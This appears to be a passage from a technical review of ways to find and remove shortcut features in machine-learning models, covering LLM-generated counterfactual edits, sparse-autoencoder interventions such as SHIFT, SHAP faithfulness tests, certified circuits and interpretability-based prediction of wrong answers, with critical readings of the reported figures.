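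A second experiment used restaurant reviews from CEBaB, selected so that mentioning the food correlated with a good or bad rating. GPT-4, a large language model, rewrote reviews to mention the food or leave it out. Adding these guided rewrites to the training data raised accuracy from 64% to 75%, while adding unguided rewrites lowered it to 62%. The guided rewrites may have done better partly because there were more of them (2,537 versus 1,000).

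Rewriting text to change its style can also change its content. In the paper's invented example, GPT-4's terser version of a discharge summary leaves out the patient's history of hypertension. This version would have the wrong label for training a model to detect hypertension. In simulations with deliberately distorted edits, the method still beat reweighting unless the distortion was severe. With a large enough training set, reweighting did better than training on the most distorted edits.

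### Edits written by machines

Automatic edits were once clearly worse than human ones. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues tested four programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training with human edits, 80.0% with no edits and at most 78.4% with automatic edits.

Wang and Culotta had more success with a simpler method that first identifies causal words. It counts a word as causal if the training data contain a nearly identical sentence with a different word in its place and the opposite label, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". The program then replaces each causal word with an antonym and reverses the label. On film reviews edited by people, a linear classifier's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.4%. With a list of 282 causal words supplied by annotators, it reached 85.7%, close to the 86.9% achieved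 by training on 1,707 hand-edited reviews, so a short list of causal words can replace most of the editing. But using the list lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 81.6% to 77.3%, while training on the hand-edited reviews caused no such drop.

Large language models can now write fluent edits cheaply, and work from 2025 focuses on which edits to request. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts from the two-word phrases most strongly associated with one label in the training data. A language model rewrites the premise so that the label changes while the hypothesis, which contains the phrase, stays the same. The phrase then appears with conflicting labels, so it no longer predicts the label. Because the method selects phrases by correlation, it may target some that the model doesn't use.

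*CoBA* (2025) uses a language model to break each text into short subject-relation-object statements, then uses these to build examples that counter several biases at once. It reports better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. It also finds that examples generated to correct one model may not work for another. This would make sense if different models rely on different shortcuts, and it is a reason to explain the particular model before editing its data.

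*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to give better ones. A language model edits an answer to make it better or worse in one respect that should matter, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The edit can also change irrelevant properties, such as length, so the method also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore the remaining differences between them.

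## Removing and monitoring features inside the model

Weakening a shortcut with edited training data requires writing the edits and training the model on them. Researchers can instead intervene on the numbers that a trained model computes between its input and its output. They have used such interventions to remove features and to predict when a model's answers will be wrong.

### Setting activations by hand

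Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. These numbers lie on the causal path from input to output, and a researcher can set them directly, just as she can change a pixel or a word in the input.

One way is to swap in a value from another input. She runs the model on two inputs and notes the value a′ that an activation takes on the second. She then runs the model on the first input again with the activation fixed at a′. For a measure m of the model's output on an input x, the effect is

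$$m\bigl(x\mid do(a=a')\bigr)-m(x)$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that reads "The teacher" or "The teachers" and has to choose between "is" and "are". Here m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If m rises sharply when the model reads "The teacher" with one neuron set to its value from "The teachers", the model uses that neuron to choose the verb.

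When there is no natural second input, the researcher can switch the component off by setting it to zero or to its average value. This has the same weakness as interventional attribution, because the component may never take that value in normal use.

A network has too many components to test one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects of many at once by multiplying the slope of m by the change in each activation. Because a single slope underestimates some effects in the earliest layers, they add up slopes at ten points between the activation's two values, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs.

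### Why neurons are the wrong unit

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a network for the toy images has two neurons, n₁ = s + c and n₂ = s − c, where s and c code shape and colour as +1 or −1. The best prediction from both features, s ln 3 + c ln 9, is then about 1.65n₁ − 0.55n₂. The interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | Log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|
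| None | 1.10s + 2.20c |
| Set n₁ to 0 | −0.55s + 0.55c |
| Set n₂ to 0 | 1.65s + 1.65c |
| Set both neurons to their average | 1.10s |

Switching off either neuron doesn't stop the model from using colour, and switching off n₁ also makes the model treat a circle as evidence for "no". Setting both neurons to their average removes colour and leaves exactly the best prediction from shape alone, but finding that intervention requires knowing how the two neurons combine to represent colour.

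A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such combinations without labels. It rewrites a list of activations x as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one readable feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part of x the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training makes this error small while penalising the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at a time. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as x has numbers. For the toy network, an ideal autoencoder would find separate features for red, green, circle and square.

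People interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable various components were, from 0 to 100. Among the components with the largest effects on a profession classifier, neurons averaged 36.0 and autoencoder features 81.5. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and inspecting their features would not reveal a shortcut encoded in that part.

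### Switching off gender in a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier with a method called SHIFT. Their data were short professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear model that read the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose parameters stayed fixed.

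The repair had four steps:

1. Estimate how much switching off each autoencoder feature would affect the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. This left 67 features with sizeable effects.
2. Inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to a person's profession. The researchers looked at texts from a general collection that activated the feature most, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant.
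3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If desired, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still off.

One of the removed features was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. One of the features kept in the model responded to "nurse" and "RN".

In the results below, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender when "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

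| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
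| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck gives the classifier only a biography's similarity to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The methods in the two rows with 55 components turned off use labelled balanced data to find the components that contribute most to gender accuracy, an advantage SHIFT doesn't have. Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

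Because the four test groups are the same size, accuracy on people who do and don't fit the training pattern can be calculated from the two overall accuracies. If P is profession accuracy and G is gender accuracy, both in percent, then accuracy is P + G − 50 on male professors and female nurses, who fit the pattern, and P − G + 50 on female professors and male nurses, who don't. SHIFT with retraining lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 95.1% on people who fit the pattern and raised it from 24.5% to 91.1% on those who didn't. If both professions are equally common, the repaired classifier is more accurate overall whenever more than about 6% of people don't fit the pattern.

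"Professor or nurse" and "man or woman" fit the training biographies and their labels equally well, so no method could have made this repair from that data alone. A person supplied the missing information by deciding what ought to matter. The resulting repair matched the overall accuracy of one that used features chosen with balanced data, and it did better in the worst group.

The experiment's artificial setup makes those decisions easy. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance, but they planted this one themselves, so they knew to look for gender. Gender also appears in ordinary words, and few people would argue that a pronoun is relevant to whether someone is a nurse. Someone reading the features of a chest X-ray model would face harder choices, such as whether to remove a feature for chest drains. The experiment is good evidence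 for premise 3 of the argument for causal explanations, that someone can remove a model's reliance on a feature, but much weaker evidence for premise 2, that someone can tell which features will fail.

### Larger models and a cheaper way to choose features

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, language models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They also report SHIFT results on Pythia-70M, but those figures match the original ones to the last decimal place, so they are probably not from a new run.

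They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso. It replaces the first step with a lasso regression that predicts the label from the features' activations, and ranks features by the size of their coefficients. The ranking is therefore observational. A person still picks out the gender features, and the researchers still switch them off. Profession accuracy was:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, overall | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, overall | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
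|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Sparse linear probe | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

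Switching features off produced most of the improvement on Pythia, but on the Gemma models it achieved little without retraining. Gender scores on Gemma had already fallen to between 50% and 53% before retraining, so the intervention removed gender information, but it apparently also damaged information about profession, which retraining restored. The simpler methods came close to SHIFT, and the concept bottleneck matched the best worst-group result on the larger model, so anyone who can list a few keywords for each profession may not need an autoencoder.

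CircuitLasso did at least as well as SHIFT here and was faster. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent inspecting features. Choosing the candidates by intervention therefore brought no visible benefit. This is not very surprising, because the ranking only has to put the gender features on the list. A person then filters the list, and the removal is itself an intervention. Gender features would also rank high under almost any method when gender predicts the label perfectly.

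In other settings, a ranking based only on observation could mislead. Yin and colleagues used regression to trace how features influence one another inside GPT-2, an older language model, and found a link between a feature for words ending in "-self" and one for hunger and thirst. They call the link a spurious correlation and suspect that the two often occur in the same sentences. Their method still did well on a benchmark of 17 tasks with known internal connections, getting an average of 3.16 connections wrong, compared with 2.98 for the best method based on intervention.

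### Whether SHAP scores match the effects of interventions

Another low-compute option is to apply an attribution method to autoencoder features instead of inputs. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether the resulting scores predict the effects of changing those features.

They took sentences from film reviews and recorded the activity of 32,768 autoencoder features in one layer of GPT-2. They then trained two small models, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. For the interventions, they switched features off or increased them inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful"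 over "awful" as the next word changed.

For 116 features that were active often enough, they averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences and compared the averages with the effects of increasing each feature. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. "Size" measures whether features with larger scores had larger effects, and "direction" measures whether features with positive scores pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful".

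| Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP only weakly predicted the size of the effects and did not predict their direction. On the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods correlated much better with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they have identified the causes.

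That conclusion is sound, but the poor result for direction has a less interesting explanation. For a linear probe with weight wⱼ, the average SHAP score of feature j is

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where x̄ⱼ is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences and μⱼ is its average over 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly luck. Averaging thus destroys the information about direction that the weight contains. In a separate test on individual sentences, which counted only active features, unaveraged SHAP scores had a correlation with direction of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other. The averaged scores had −0.31 and −0.44.

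The test also compares two different systems, since SHAP explained the probes while the interventions measured GPT-2. A probe can use a feature to classify a review as positive even if GPT-2 doesn't use that feature to choose the next word, just as a network can identify the scanner model from a hip radiograph without needing that information. Xie and Al-Moubayed made this comparison deliberately, because people use probes to draw conclusions about the underlying language model. Their results are a good reason not to draw those conclusions, but they are weak evidence about whether SHAP is faithful to the model it explains.

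They also edited sentences so they would know the source of the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC was only 0.52, about chance, when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect. All these results come from one layer of one small model on one task.

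### Keeping only a circuit

SHIFT removes a few features and keeps everything else. The opposite intervention keeps only a circuit, a small part of the network supposed to be responsible for one behaviour, and switches off the rest. Researchers find a circuit using a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few photographs can change which circuit they find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on the particular examples.

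For each of 100 image classes, they took 50 photographs and randomly deleted each one with probability 0.6. They ran an existing circuit-finding method on what was left and repeated this 1,000 times. A component entered the certified circuit only if they could be confident that its chance of selection was above 95%. With deletion probability p and threshold τ, they prove that these decisions stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

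$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph. It applies only to the choice of components, not to accuracy on new images.

Accuracy under shift comes from separate experiments on ResNet-101, an image classifier. The circuits came from ordinary photographs:

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
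|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Unusual settings, poses or weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |

These figures overstate the gain in robustness because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. The crocodile circuit, for example, could have scored 100% by answering "crocodile" every time. The whole network had to recognise each image without being specialised for the right answer. A developer would have to know what was in a photograph before choosing a circuit to classify it. Even ordinary circuits beat the whole network by 53 points on the deceptive photographs, which suggests that much of the gain comes from switching off the competing classes.

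The comparison between the two kinds of circuit is fairer, but a more specialised circuit can still score higher without being better at telling classes apart. Certification improved the best accuracy by at most about 2 points on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

The language experiments avoid this problem because one circuit must handle every prompt in a task. In the hardest task, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. When the researchers added distracting clauses, the whole model got 79% of prompts right, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. This is some evidence that removing unstable components helps under shift. But the researchers used only 100 test prompts, and reported the circuit size and certification settings that did best on them.

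The pictures that activate each component show what certification removed. For digital watches, the certified circuit kept components that respond to watch faces and dials, and dropped some that respond to hands and wrists because their selection depended on which photographs remained. Testing stability across subsets of the same data can't reveal a shortcut that is present throughout the data. If every photograph had shown a wrist, the wrist components might have been just as stable as the others.

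### Predicting wrong answers

Knowing which internal variables a model uses can also help people decide when to trust its answers. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model.

One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A correct procedure checks two conditions, that the price is above the lower bound and that it is below the upper bound. To find where the model represents each condition, the researchers search for a set of directions Q in its activations r that they can swap between prompts:

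$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The formula takes the part of r along Q from a source prompt and the rest from a base prompt. The search adjusts Q until the model's answers after the swap match the answers the correct procedure would give.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, then uses these directions to check new answers. Suppose the training prompts were in dollars, and a new prompt asks whether an item at 8 lira costs between 5 and 10 lira. The model answers "yes". To check this answer:

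1. Take a dollar prompt that the model is known to answer correctly, such as an item at $4 with bounds of $6 and $12. The answer is "no" because the price is below the lower bound.
2. Replace the part of its activations that represents "above the lower bound" with the corresponding part from the lira prompt.
3. See if the model's answer changes to "yes". It should, because the lira price is above its lower bound and $4 is already below $12.
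4. Repeat with other dollar prompts and with the condition for the upper bound. The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer.

If the lira sign had disrupted the comparison inside the model, the swapped-in part would often fail to produce the expected answer. A low score is therefore a warning that the original "yes" may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two common alternatives, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. A correctness probe is a classifier trained to distinguish right from wrong answers, here using the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On ordinary dollar prompts, the probe did best, with an AUC of 0.955 against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the prompts used lira, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual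 simulation fell only to 0.856.

The full study covered five tasks and ten kinds of shift. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier baselines and did best on eight of the ten shifts. Six of those eight were:

| Task | What changed | Best confidence score | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges | Currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
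| Who receives an object | Language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities | Language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts about entities | Examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instructions to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter | Wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The advantage was large when the researchers knew the whole procedure, as they did for comparing prices, and small when they knew only part of it. For the exams, which range from algebra to international law, they knew little more than how the model picks an option. This pattern limits the method's usefulness, because anyone who can write down the full procedure for comparing prices can compute the answer without a language model.

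Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects on the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

The method doesn't change the model, so accuracy on the price questions was 96% in dollars and 91% in lira with or without the check. A developer could use the scores to send doubtful answers to a person.
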